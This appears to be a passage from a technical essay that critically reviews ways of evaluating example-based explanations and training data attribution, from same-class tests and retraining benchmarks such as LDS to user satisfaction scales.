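The guarantee is also weaker with more than two classes, because the probabilities then affect the direction of the residual. Suppose the model is split evenly between A and C on a test input and predicts A, and is split evenly between B and C on a training case with label B. Then $\cos(r, r')$ is 0.5 even though the labels differ. The guarantee still holds for an untrained model, however. With all weights at zero and ten classes, each class gets a probability of 10%, and $\cos(r, r')$ is 1 for equal labels and $-1/9$ for different ones, so the model would again get a perfect score on non-negative features.

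The CIFAR10 logistic regression in the experiments labelled only 35% of the photographs correctly, but gradient cosine still scored 1.00 on the same-class test. In roughly 65% of the explanations, the top example therefore came from the class that the model had wrongly predicted.

The derivation carries over in part to neural networks. A network's output layer is a logistic regression on the last embedding, so the same formula applies to that layer's share of the gradient, with the embedding in place of the input. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that $\cos(r, r')$ also separates training images of the predicted class from the others on the CIFAR10 network. But $\cos(r, r')$ alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so they conclude that the full gradient still matters.

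But for logistic regression, the subclass results have the same weakness. The subclass test uses two merged classes, so the weights can affect the ranking only through the predicted label. On AGNews with logistic regression, cosine on raw inputs scored 0.53 and gradient cosine scored 0.72. Apart from a possible constant term in the model, the two metrics differ here only in that gradient cosine never ranks a story with the other label first.

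### Searching only within the predicted class

Gradient cosine filters by label as a side effect. A program can also filter explicitly, by discarding every training case whose label differs from the model's output and then finding the nearest remaining cases. The same-class score is then 100%, and every example users see supports the model's prediction.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) did not apply the filter in *Explaining Models*, and their results show what it would have hidden. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend, using five features grouped into broad categories: race, age, type of charge, number of earlier convictions and whether there were juvenile convictions. Only 200 combinations of these are possible, and the training data covered 4,222 people, so most defendants had several exact matches. The explanation gave the percentage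 of these matches whose label agreed with the prediction.

In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the prediction it was supposed to support. In 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which is little support for a claim about someone's future. These ranges overlap, so the percentages can't be added. A label filter would have hidden all the contradictions. For example, if a defendant was predicted to reoffend but only three of their ten exact matches did, the filter would have shown only those three.

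Dodge (2022) later argued more radically, in *Position*, that examples are sound evidence only for models that reason by cases, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. In his view, presenting neighbours for any other model implies a way of reasoning that the model doesn't use, and he calls the contradictions a symptom of this mismatch. He also cites studies in which people disliked such explanations, but his argument about soundness doesn't depend on them.

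The charge is fair against any explanation that says the model made its decision because of the neighbours. It is less damaging if the program presents them simply as people with the same recorded features and shows all their outcomes, because neighbours who contradict the prediction can then be useful information. A logistic regression pools evidence from the whole dataset, so its prediction may reasonably differ from the outcomes of three identical people if hundreds of similar people had the opposite outcome. Or the features may be too coarse to separate people who behave differently, which someone judging the prediction would want to know. The filter removes this information in both cases.

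### Selecting for typicality, then measuring it

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, combine a label filter with a prototype. Their network reads digits in Kannada, a script that most of their participants couldn't read. For each digit, they take the median brightness of every pixel across the training images, which gives a prototype $P_c$. They also identify regions of the image that matter to the network for that digit and describe them with masks $M^i$, which keep the important pixels and blank out the rest. The method then scores each training image $N$ of the predicted class by

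$$L = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \rVert^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel and $\rho$ is a constant. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

To evaluate the method, Ford and Keane took 50 correct and 50 incorrect predictions and measured how far the examples were from the prototype. The average distance was 4.14, compared with 5.55 for a twin system that looks for the nearest neighbours of the test image. They conclude that their examples represent the class better. But the method searches for images close to the prototype, so the evaluation is circular in the way Dembinsky and colleagues describe. The masks make the distance used in the search slightly different from the one used in the evaluation, but the comparison can't show that closeness to the prototype makes an explanation better.

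Another of Ford and Keane's measurements is more informative because the method doesn't optimise it. The method's examples were farther from the test image than the twin system's (6.87 compared with 4.92), because its formula has no term for the test image. Applied to every training image of a class, as Ford and Keane describe, the formula would give the same three examples for every test image that the network classifies as a 4. These examples are prototypes rather than similar cases. Prototypes may be a sensible choice for people who don't know what a Kannada 4 looks like. Ford and Keane's user study is much better evidence on this than the distances, because the participants' answers could have supported the method or counted against it.

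### Replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier

A developer can meet Dodge's objection by making the prediction with a model that does reason by cases, such as the nearest-neighbour wrapper box described earlier. The agreement between the examples and the output is then real, but it applies to the wrapper box, not the original network.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, found that the switch loses little accuracy. With the language model BART-large, the network classified 80.9% of statements correctly in a test of toxic language, and the nearest-neighbour wrapper box classified 81.6% correctly. On a larger task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the differences across three language models ranged from a gain of 0.11 percentage points to a loss of 0.77.

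The two systems can have similar accuracy and still disagree on individual cases. If they made their mistakes on entirely different statements, they would disagree on more than a third of the toxicity test. A developer who keeps using the network but explains its answers with the wrapper box's neighbours would then sometimes explain an answer the network didn't give. Even if the two systems always agreed, that wouldn't show that the network reaches its answers by comparing cases.

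High agreement is also easy to get from the last embedding, because training arranges it to separate the classes. Hanawa and colleagues found that on CIFAR10, the nearest neighbour in the last embedding of MobileNetV2, their largest network, had the predicted label in practically every case. When they merged the classes and retrained the network, the embedding lost much of the information that wasn't needed for the label, and the nearest neighbour belonged to the right subclass only 29% of the time.

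Even a wrapper box can involve some filtering by label. Suppose five neighbours vote three to two for "toxic" and the screen has room for one. If the nearest is a harmless statement, its label contradicts the prediction. Su and colleagues suggest that it may be more intuitive to display neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. They acknowledge that showing fewer cases than the classifier used makes the explanation less faithful.

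### Comparing a score with random weights and random examples

A developer can find out how much of a score comes from the selection procedure by recomputing it, once with random model weights and once with examples drawn at random from the predicted class. If random weights hardly change the score, it doesn't measure what the model has learned, and if random examples hardly change it, it doesn't measure how well the metric chooses within the class.

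The first comparison differs from the model randomisation test, which measures whether the ranking changes. Gradient cosine passes the randomisation test because a model with random weights often predicts a different label, so its examples come from a different class and the ranking changes completely. But on a two-class logistic regression with non-negative features, the new examples match the new label just as reliably, and the same-class score stays at 1.00.

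Random examples of the predicted class also score 1.00 on the same-class test, slightly better than gradient cosine's 0.996. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both of Hanawa and colleagues' class tests, instead draws its random examples from the whole training set, so it gives the expected score of a random method as $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, a method that only filtered by label would then seem to beat chance by 90 percentage points.

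The comparison is more favourable for the subclass test. If $C$ equally common classes are merged into two, a random example of the predicted class matches the subclass with probability $2/C$. The table compares this probability with some of the scores Hanawa and colleagues report for neural networks.

| Metric and network | Subclass score | Random examples of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine, MNIST | 0.97 | 0.20 |
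| Gradient cosine, CIFAR10 (MobileNetV2) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Distance in last embedding, CIFAR10 (MobileNetV2) | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gradient cosine, AGNews | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Influence functions, AGNews | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Gradient cosine clearly does more than filter by label, though on AGNews the margin is small. Its limits are more obvious when several examples are shown. On the smaller CIFAR10 network, the top ten examples all had the predicted label in 92% of cases, but all belonged to the right subclass in only 1%. Requiring all ten to match is strict, and random examples would almost never pass, but a user who sees ten "animals" next to a cat will usually find some that aren't cats.

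A metric can beat random examples without depending on the model's training. On the MNIST logistic regression, gradient cosine scored 0.98 on the subclass test. Because there are only two merged classes, a model with random weights would give exactly the same examples as the trained model wherever the two predicted the same label. Cosine on raw pixels, which uses no model, scored 0.96. Gradient cosine scored high because images of the same digit, such as two handwritten 7s, look alike.

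Both comparisons have precedents in research on training data attribution, which estimates how much each training case contributed to an output. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computes attributions from a trained network and from a randomly initialised one. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) reports a retraining test that removes either the top-ranked cases or, as a baseline, random cases of the same class. Only removing the top-ranked cases lowers the model's confidence.

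Changing under randomisation doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient for methods that score input features, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task. The same holds for explanations by example. A metric that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would give useless examples that differed for every network.

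### The case for a minimum requirement

Hanawa and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the same-class test is trivial, and replied that several metrics fail it, including the already well-known influence functions. A test that a widely used method fails has some value, regardless of what passing it shows.

The test is also good at catching coding mistakes. A programmer who confuses the two sign conventions for influence functions will display the cases that count most strongly against each prediction. In the example above, that would be the identical input with label B. A same-class score far below chance would expose the error before anyone recruits participants for a study.

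The argument supports using the test to reject metrics but not to rank those that remain, because passing isn't evidence in favor of a metric that couldn't have failed. Hanawa and colleagues do some ranking of this kind when they recommend gradient cosine partly for its near-perfect score. They are more cautious in their conclusion, saying that the tests cover only limited aspects of faithfulness and plausibility and that further criteria are needed.

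Even as a minimum requirement, the same-class test suits some readers better than others. A bank customer who reads that her loan was refused because a similar customer's loan was approved will reasonably think something has gone wrong. But a developer looking for wrong labels, like those behind the misread handwritten 6, may want to see the approved customer's file, which a metric that always passes the test would never rank first.

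## Tests against what the model learned from its data

A developer who wants to know whether the approved customer's file affected the refusal can delete the file, retrain the model and compare the outputs. No rule for selecting examples can guarantee the result, because it depends on what the model learns from the remaining data. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so much of the research is about ways to do less of it.

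### Leaving out one case

Researchers call this test leave-one-out retraining. If $\hat{\theta}$ are the parameters after training on all the data and $\hat{\theta}_{-z}$ the parameters after training without case $z$, the effect of $z$ is the change in the loss on the test case:

$$\Delta(z, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta}_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta}).$$

Suppose the full model gives the photograph an 80% probability of being a cat. The loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.223$. Without a certain tabby in the training data, the probability falls to 78% and the loss rises to 0.248, so the tabby has an effect of 0.025. Without a certain fox, the probability rises to 81% and the loss falls to 0.211. The fox's effect is −0.012, which means that including it made the model less confident that the photograph shows a cat.

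Koh and Liang used this test to check influence functions, which estimate the same quantity without retraining. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the real changes. This is an easy case, though, because the model's loss is convex.

Neural networks are harder to test this way, partly because retraining takes so long. Going by the timings in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a small network takes three to five minutes to train on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR10 on one processor. Retraining it once for each picture left out would take roughly 100 to 170 days.

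The other difficulty is noise. Training starts from random weights and uses the cases in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the loss on the cat photograph typically varies by 0.05 between runs, a single comparison could easily miss the tabby's effect of 0.025 or give it the wrong sign. Averaging over many runs helps, but *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) points out that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. To measure the tabby's effect to within about 0.005, the developer would need 200 runs with the tabby and 200 without it.

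Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, did this on a small scale with the language model GPT-2 small. They took 1,024 training passages, picked 50 at random and trained the model without each in turn. They repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the data, making 2,550 training runs. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the scores from LoRIF, their compressed version of influence functions, and 0.36 with those from an earlier version called LoGRA. The scores contain some information about each passage's effect, but they are far from reliable.

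Ilyas and Engstrom deal with the noise by changing the question. Let $f$ be the output of a model trained on some version of the data and $\hat{f}$ an attribution method's prediction of it. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

A better method can reduce the first part, but the second comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every method. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the seed, so that the output varies only with the data. This suits explanations well because a loan applicant, for example, wants to know about the model used to refuse the loan, not the average of all the models the bank might have trained.

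Fixing the seed doesn't help with near-duplicates. If the training data contains 50 similar tabbies, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even if removing all 50 would stop the model from recognising the cat.

### Predicting the outputs of retrained models

Removing many cases at once reveals the combined effect of near-duplicates, and the effects are large enough to stand out from the noise. The usual test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, trains a model on each and records its output $f(S_j)$ on the test case. An attribution method has already given each training case $i$ a score $\tau_i$. As Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *dattri*, the predicted output for a subset is simply the sum of the scores of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions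 and the real outputs:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\Big[\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big]_{j=1}^{M},\; \big[f(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

For example, suppose a method scores four training pictures A, B, C and D at 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Probability of "cat" after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 90% |
| A, C | 0.6 | 70% |
| B, D | 0.1 | 75% |
| C, D | −0.1 | 40% |

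The method gets the order right except for the middle two subsets, so the LDS is 0.8. A perfect order would give 1, and random scores would give about 0 on average.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, train on each of the $M$ subsets $R$ times with different seeds and average the outputs, which takes $MR$ runs. The same retrained models can be used for every test case, and they average the LDS over up to 2,000 test cases.

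Older attribution methods do badly on this test. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR10, the older methods' predictions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the real outputs. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, they did no better than guessing. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, achieved correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 in the same two settings. MAGIC works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the output responds to a small change in the weight of each training case. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because it predicts the model from one fixed seed while the older methods aim to predict the average over seeds, but the gap is very wide.

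MAGIC takes as much computation as three to five training runs for every test case. A bank could run it for one disputed loan but probably not for a thousand. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by working backwards from weighted combinations of test cases and estimating each case's result from these.

Li and colleagues also calculated the LDS of a metric that compares embeddings. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.39 for EK-FAC, a slower approximation of influence functions. Yet in experiments by Hanawa and colleagues, cosine similarity on the last embedding found an example of the predicted class 89% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, and similarity scores were not designed to be added up, as the LDS requires. Still, the results suggest that a metric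 can do well on the same-class test while revealing almost nothing about which training data the output depended on.

The LDS itself is limited because it adds up scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it learns from group 1 or 2 and also from group 3 or 4. All four groups are equally important, so a fair method gives them equal scores. Groups 1 and 2 then have the same total score as groups 1 and 3, but the model fails when trained on the first pair and succeeds when trained on the second.

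For explanations by example, a bigger limitation is that the LDS evaluates the scores of all the training cases together, so the three pictures a user sees, out of 50,000, barely affect it. Researchers can test the top of the ranking by removing only the highest-scoring cases. Li and colleagues did this for ten test passages, using a training set of 232,585 passages. Removing the top 128 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.87 on average, while removing the bottom 128 lowered it by 0.07. The top 128 passages clearly mattered, but users would not read that many.

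### Scoring a set small enough to read

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) evaluates the few examples that a user would see. Its selection relevance score measures how well the gradients of the chosen examples can rebuild the gradient of the test case, and it requires no retraining.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the test case, and let the columns of $A$ be the gradients of the $k$ chosen examples. A program looks for weights $t$ that bring $At$ close to $g$. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so $At$ is a weighted average of the examples' gradients. The score compares the squared length of the test gradient with the squared error, each averaged over cases:

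$$\xi^{SR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g - At \rVert^2\big]}.$$

Schoenegger and Roth report the score in decibels, as $10 \log_{10} \xi^{SR}$. At 10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the squared length of the gradient, and at 0 dB the two are equal. For instance, if $g = (2, 0)$, two examples with gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ rebuild it perfectly. Two examples that both have the gradient $(2, 1)$ leave a squared error of 1 against a squared length of 4, which gives 6 dB. The score is therefore higher for examples that complement each other than for examples that repeat each other.

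Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models (OLMo-2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B) on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers. They explained 1,000 test cases with sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples, drawn from 86,600 candidates. They ranked the candidates with DataInf, which approximates influence functions; LESS, which compares gradients; and BM25, a search-engine formula that measures word overlap.

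From each gradient-based ranking, they took the examples that most supported the output ("most helpful"), those that most opposed it ("most harmful"), those with the largest scores of either sign ("most influential") and those with scores closest to zero ("least influential"). BM25 scores are never negative, so they used only the last two groups for BM25. They also devised a strategy to balance influence with coverage, which picks examples from the top 100 candidates so that each of the 100 resembles at least one chosen example. The table gives the average scores in decibels for sets of ten examples.

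| Selection | The two gradient-based rankings | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 and −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Most harmful | −22.5 and −21.8 | |
| Most helpful | −21.5 and −21.8 | |
| Most influential, balanced equally with coverage | −20.3 and −20.2 | **30.0** |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential | **−0.1** and **−0.1** | −1.0 |

Showing the top ten examples from gradient-based rankings did far worse than showing ten at random. Only the least influential examples beat random choice, and the pattern was much the same when Schoenegger and Roth combined all four set sizes. They consider this reasonable for explanations meant to support the output, because removing the least influential examples would change the output least.

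The arithmetic suggests a less favorable interpretation. Because the weights must add up to 1, they can't shrink a long gradient. Suppose the test gradient has length 1 and the only example has a gradient that points in exactly the same direction but is 14 times as long. The squared error is $13^2 = 169$, so the score is −22 dB. An example with a gradient of almost zero rebuilds almost nothing and scores about 0 dB, so by this measure the least influential examples are about as good as no examples, which would also score 0 dB.

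Errors as large as those in the table are possible only if the chosen gradients are much longer than the test gradient. Large gradients, a known problem that also hurts influence functions on the same-class test, may therefore explain part of the result. They may not explain all of it, since Schoenegger and Roth saw no substantial differences in the rankings when they tried other constraints on the weights in preliminary experiments.

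### Is the gradient score another self-consistency check?

A program can compute the selection relevance score from the model's own gradients, without users or retraining, so the score fits the definition of a self-consistency check. DataInf and LESS mostly fail it, so they don't pass by construction, but a method that searched for the set with the smallest reconstruction error would always do well. The coverage strategy is somewhat like such a method because it measures resemblance between gradients, so its gain of two to three decibels on the gradient-based rankings is weak evidence that it produces better explanations.

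BM25 doesn't use gradients, so its high scores aren't circular in this way. But they may depend little on training, since two nearly identical texts have nearly identical gradients in any network, trained or not. Recomputing the scores with random weights would show how much they depend on what the model learned.

Schoenegger and Roth validated their score with a fine-tuning experiment. They trained the model for one more step on the chosen examples $S$, and trained a copy for one step on an equally large random set $R$. "Prediction support" compares the probabilities $p_S$ and $p_R$ that the two resulting models give to the original output $y$ for the input $x$:

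$$\text{support}(S) = \ln \frac{p_S(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

As a sanity check, they used the test case itself as $S$, and it beat the random set 98.5% of the time. They also measured "prediction shift", or how much the chosen examples change the model's whole range of possible outputs, in any direction, compared with the random set. The table shows how both measures correlate with the selection relevance score, with ranges across the three language models.

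| Sets of examples | Correlation with support | Correlation with shift |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Above 0 dB, all methods | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Above 0 dB, BM25 | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Above 0 dB, DataInf | −0.42 to −0.06 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Above 0 dB, LESS | −0.38 to −0.06 | 0.26 to 0.68 |

Across all sets, the score predicted almost nothing. Schoenegger and Roth argue that this is expected because training on irrelevant examples shouldn't push the output in any particular direction. They rely on the correlation of 0.58 for sets above 0 dB, but that figure combines methods with opposite results. Sets with higher scores gave the output more support with BM25 but less with DataInf and LESS, even though they changed the model's outputs more. The validation therefore supports the score for examples chosen by word overlap but fails for examples chosen by gradient, where the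 worry about circularity arises.

Even for BM25, the validation isn't fully independent of the score, because both depend on the same gradients. After one small training step, the change in the test loss depends mainly on the dot products between the test gradient and the examples' gradients. An extra step shows what the finished model would learn from the examples, which may differ from what it learned from them during training. Schoenegger and Roth themselves describe relevance as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

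### Benchmarks for language models

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that even the LDS takes hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for large language models. Their benchmark instead measures how useful attribution scores are for finding unsafe training examples, tracing facts to their sources and choosing training data.

The first job is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. Methods are scored on how close to the top they rank the unsafe examples. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.01. In a harder version, the harmless data includes polite refusals of unsafe requests. The second job is to find the documents that support a fact, and the score is the share of them that appear in the top 50. Names in these documents are replaced, such as Microsoft with Google, so that methods can't succeed by matching words.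 The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, except for WildGuard, a separate classifier that detects unsafe text.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | **0.99** | 0.59 | **0.63** |
| Gradient cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 | **0.63** |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| BM25 | | | 0.31 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | **0.82** | |

WildGuard did best on the harder version although it uses no information about how the model under study was trained, so a high score on this job is not evidence that a method has found what influenced the model. For the third job, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the data that each method selected. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model answered 58.4% of questions correctly with data chosen by gradient cosine, 61.2% with embedding similarity and 60.2% with random choice. Gradient cosine also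 took 11 times as much computation as random choice.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created a benchmark in which the sources of each fact are certain. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so only the documents stating a fact could have taught it. An attribution method ranks the training documents, and if $N$ documents state a fact, the method's score is the share of those $N$ that appear in its top $N$. With one document per fact, TRAK, an established method, scored about 0.9. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it scored below 0.1, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero.

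Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. The methods average over a whole document, though only a few words state the fact. The usual loss also gives those words little weight once the model has learned them, because the gradient for a word predicted with probability $p$ contains the factor $1 - p$, which is then close to zero. Removing this factor and averaging only the ten highest-scoring words or word pieces in each document raised the scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

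They also tested the first of these changes by retraining, on a benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy by 8% without the change and by 40% with it. This is better evidence than the recovery of known sources, because it shows that the model depended on the documents.

Researchers can also look for the causes of a general tendency instead of a single output. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the test output with a direction in the model's embeddings that represents a trait, such as "evil". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of ordinary and harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then ranked the training examples by influence, retrained on parts of the data and had another language model rate the resulting models for evil from 0 to 100. With insecure code, the model scored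 about 1 when trained on the full mixture and roughly ten times as high when trained on only the most influential examples.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four mixtures. A simpler version, which only compares each example's embedding with the direction for the trait, was 20 times as fast, taking 57 seconds instead of 1,161 for 1,000 examples. But it sometimes failed completely when the training data was unlike the test questions, as with wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. These results help developers clean their data, but they don't explain why the model gave a user a particular answer.

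### What influence means for a reader

Retraining tests can show that the examples affected the model, but a reader may still learn nothing from them. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant LoRIF's top example was to each of 1,000 prompts answered by OLMo-3 7B. LoRIF had outperformed rival methods at finding examples that made OLMo's answer more likely after one more training step, but the language model rated 18% of its top examples completely irrelevant and only 39% closely related or nearly identical to the prompt.

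An example may have had an effect even if it looks irrelevant, but a user who can't see the connection has little use for it. An example nearly identical to the case being explained might be easy to understand and still have had no effect, because the model had already learned the same thing from hundreds of others. Schoenegger and Roth leave open whether their selections help users, and whether explanations by example are useful at all, since answering either question "would require dedicated user studies".

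## Satisfaction as the criterion

Researchers often test whether explanations by example help users by asking them in a questionnaire how satisfied they are. There is an argument that no other test could matter more, because an explanation succeeds if it meets the need of the person it is for, and nobody is better placed than that person to judge whether it does. On this view, if a loan applicant reads about a similar customer and is satisfied, the explanation was a good one, whatever the result of a retraining test.

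### What the argument assumes

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, agree that an explanation is for someone. They regard explaining as an interaction, because what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and is trying to do. The training images behind the misread handwritten 6 fit this view, since they help some readers and baffle others. But several people may want an explanation of the same output, and the argument leaves open whose satisfaction counts. For example, a similar customer's file might satisfy the loan officer, who wants to get on with the next application, but not the applicant.

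Whether a satisfied person has had their need met depends on the need. Hoffman and colleagues list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation, and pair each with a goal. Some goals are feelings. A person who asks how the system works wants the satisfaction of having understood it. Other goals are practical, such as making fewer mistakes, which is what a person wants when they ask how to avoid the system's failures. A doctor could be fully satisfied with three similar X-rays as an explanation and still accept a wrong diagnosis from the system. Even when the goal is a feeling, the feeling alone is usually not enough, because people who want to understand a system don't just want to feel that they do. A patient who only wants reassurance may be an exception, but reassurance is harmful if the diagnosis is wrong.

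The weakest assumption is that people are the best judges of whether an explanation met their need. They know whether they are bored, confused or pleased, and usually what they wanted, but they are much worse at judging what they have learned. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) describes an experiment with three methods, LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which explain a detector's output by identifying words in the text. Participants predicted the detector's output before and after seeing explanations. They rated LIME the most useful and tended to agree that it would help them do better in the second round. Those who had seen LIME's explanations then did 13% worse than before. Participants did slightly better after seeing explanations from SHAP and Anchor, which they had rated lower, though these gains could have been due to chance.

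Taking a test can correct people's judgments of how well they understand a system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of a system lower after a test on it. A questionnaire given right after people read an explanation misses this correction.

### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users rate it after working with the system. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish satisfaction from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a checklist, without reference to a particular user or situation.

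To measure satisfaction, they drafted nine statements for users to agree or disagree with. One is that the user understands the explanation. The others are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail, has irrelevant details, seems complete, shows the user how to use the tool, is useful for the user's goals, shows how accurate the tool is, and lets the user judge when to trust the tool.

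They then asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If $n$ of $N$ raters consider a statement essential or useful, its content validity ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2},$$

which runs from −1 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). The average was 0.60 among computer scientists, meaning that about 80% of their ratings were favourable, and 0.43 among raters with doctorates. Hoffman and colleagues cite 0.50 as the critical value but still consider the agreement reasonably high. Many raters found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and it is the only one where agreement signals a bad explanation, so Hoffman and colleagues left it out when they recalculated the results.

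The scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the answers to all the statements rise and fall together. A high value suggests that the statements measure a single thing, but it doesn't show whether that thing is understanding.

Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control and how phones find directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers at one of the researchers' institutes rated the explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few raters it narrowly missed statistical significance (p < 0.08, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

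This is weak support for such a widely applicable scale, and the test was also easy. Noticing that an explanation of cruise control is short and rambling is much easier than noticing that three plausible cat pictures had nothing to do with the model's output. The scale's statements also don't suit examples well, because most refer to an explanation of how the tool works. Three cat pictures don't describe how a classifier works, so a careful user might give them low marks for completeness even if no better examples existed.

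Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that good, satisfying explanations give users a better mental model of the system, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They don't treat satisfaction as the final criterion, since they recommend measuring each of these separately, which would be unnecessary if satisfaction guaranteed the rest.

### What makes a counterfactual satisfying

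A single satisfaction score doesn't show what people liked. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 206 people who each rated 30 counterfactual explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. One explanation was about a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week and earned less than average. According to the explanation, she would have to get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average.

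Domnich and colleagues excluded ten raters whose answers looked unreliable and fitted a linear formula to the other 5,880 sets of ratings:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{satisfaction} \approx{}& 0.18 + 0.36\,\text{trust} + 0.36\,\text{feasibility} + 0.17\,\text{completeness} \\
&+ 0.08\,\text{complexity} + 0.07\,\text{consistency} + 0.02\,\text{fairness} - 0.07\,\text{understandability}.
\end{aligned}
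$$

Feasibility means that the person could realistically make the change, and trust means believing that the change would bring about the result. The scales run from 1 to 6, except for complexity, which runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex). If one explanation scores two points higher than another on feasibility and the same on everything else, the formula predicts 0.72 points more satisfaction with it. Every scenario with a low fairness rating also had low satisfaction, but these scenarios scored badly on other qualities too, so fairness added little to the prediction. Its small coefficient therefore doesn't mean that people ignored it.

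The formula explained 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, it still explained 58%, and completeness became the strongest predictor. To see whether the approach works for new explanations, Domnich and colleagues trained models on 24 scenarios and tested them on the other six. Linear regression explained 72% of the variation in those six, with a typical error of 0.89 points. When they sorted satisfaction into low, medium and high, their models predicted the right level 70% to 76% of the time for new scenarios and up to 78% for a random sample of ratings. Always guessing "low" would have been right 45% of the time.

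These figures make satisfaction look easier for a developer to predict than it is. The formula needs people's ratings of the seven qualities, so the developer would still have to recruit raters and could simply ask them about satisfaction. The ratings also overlap heavily. A single underlying factor accounted for about 40% of the variation in the seven qualities, and Domnich and colleagues suggest that people form one overall impression of an explanation. To some extent, the formula therefore uses one measure of that impression to predict another.

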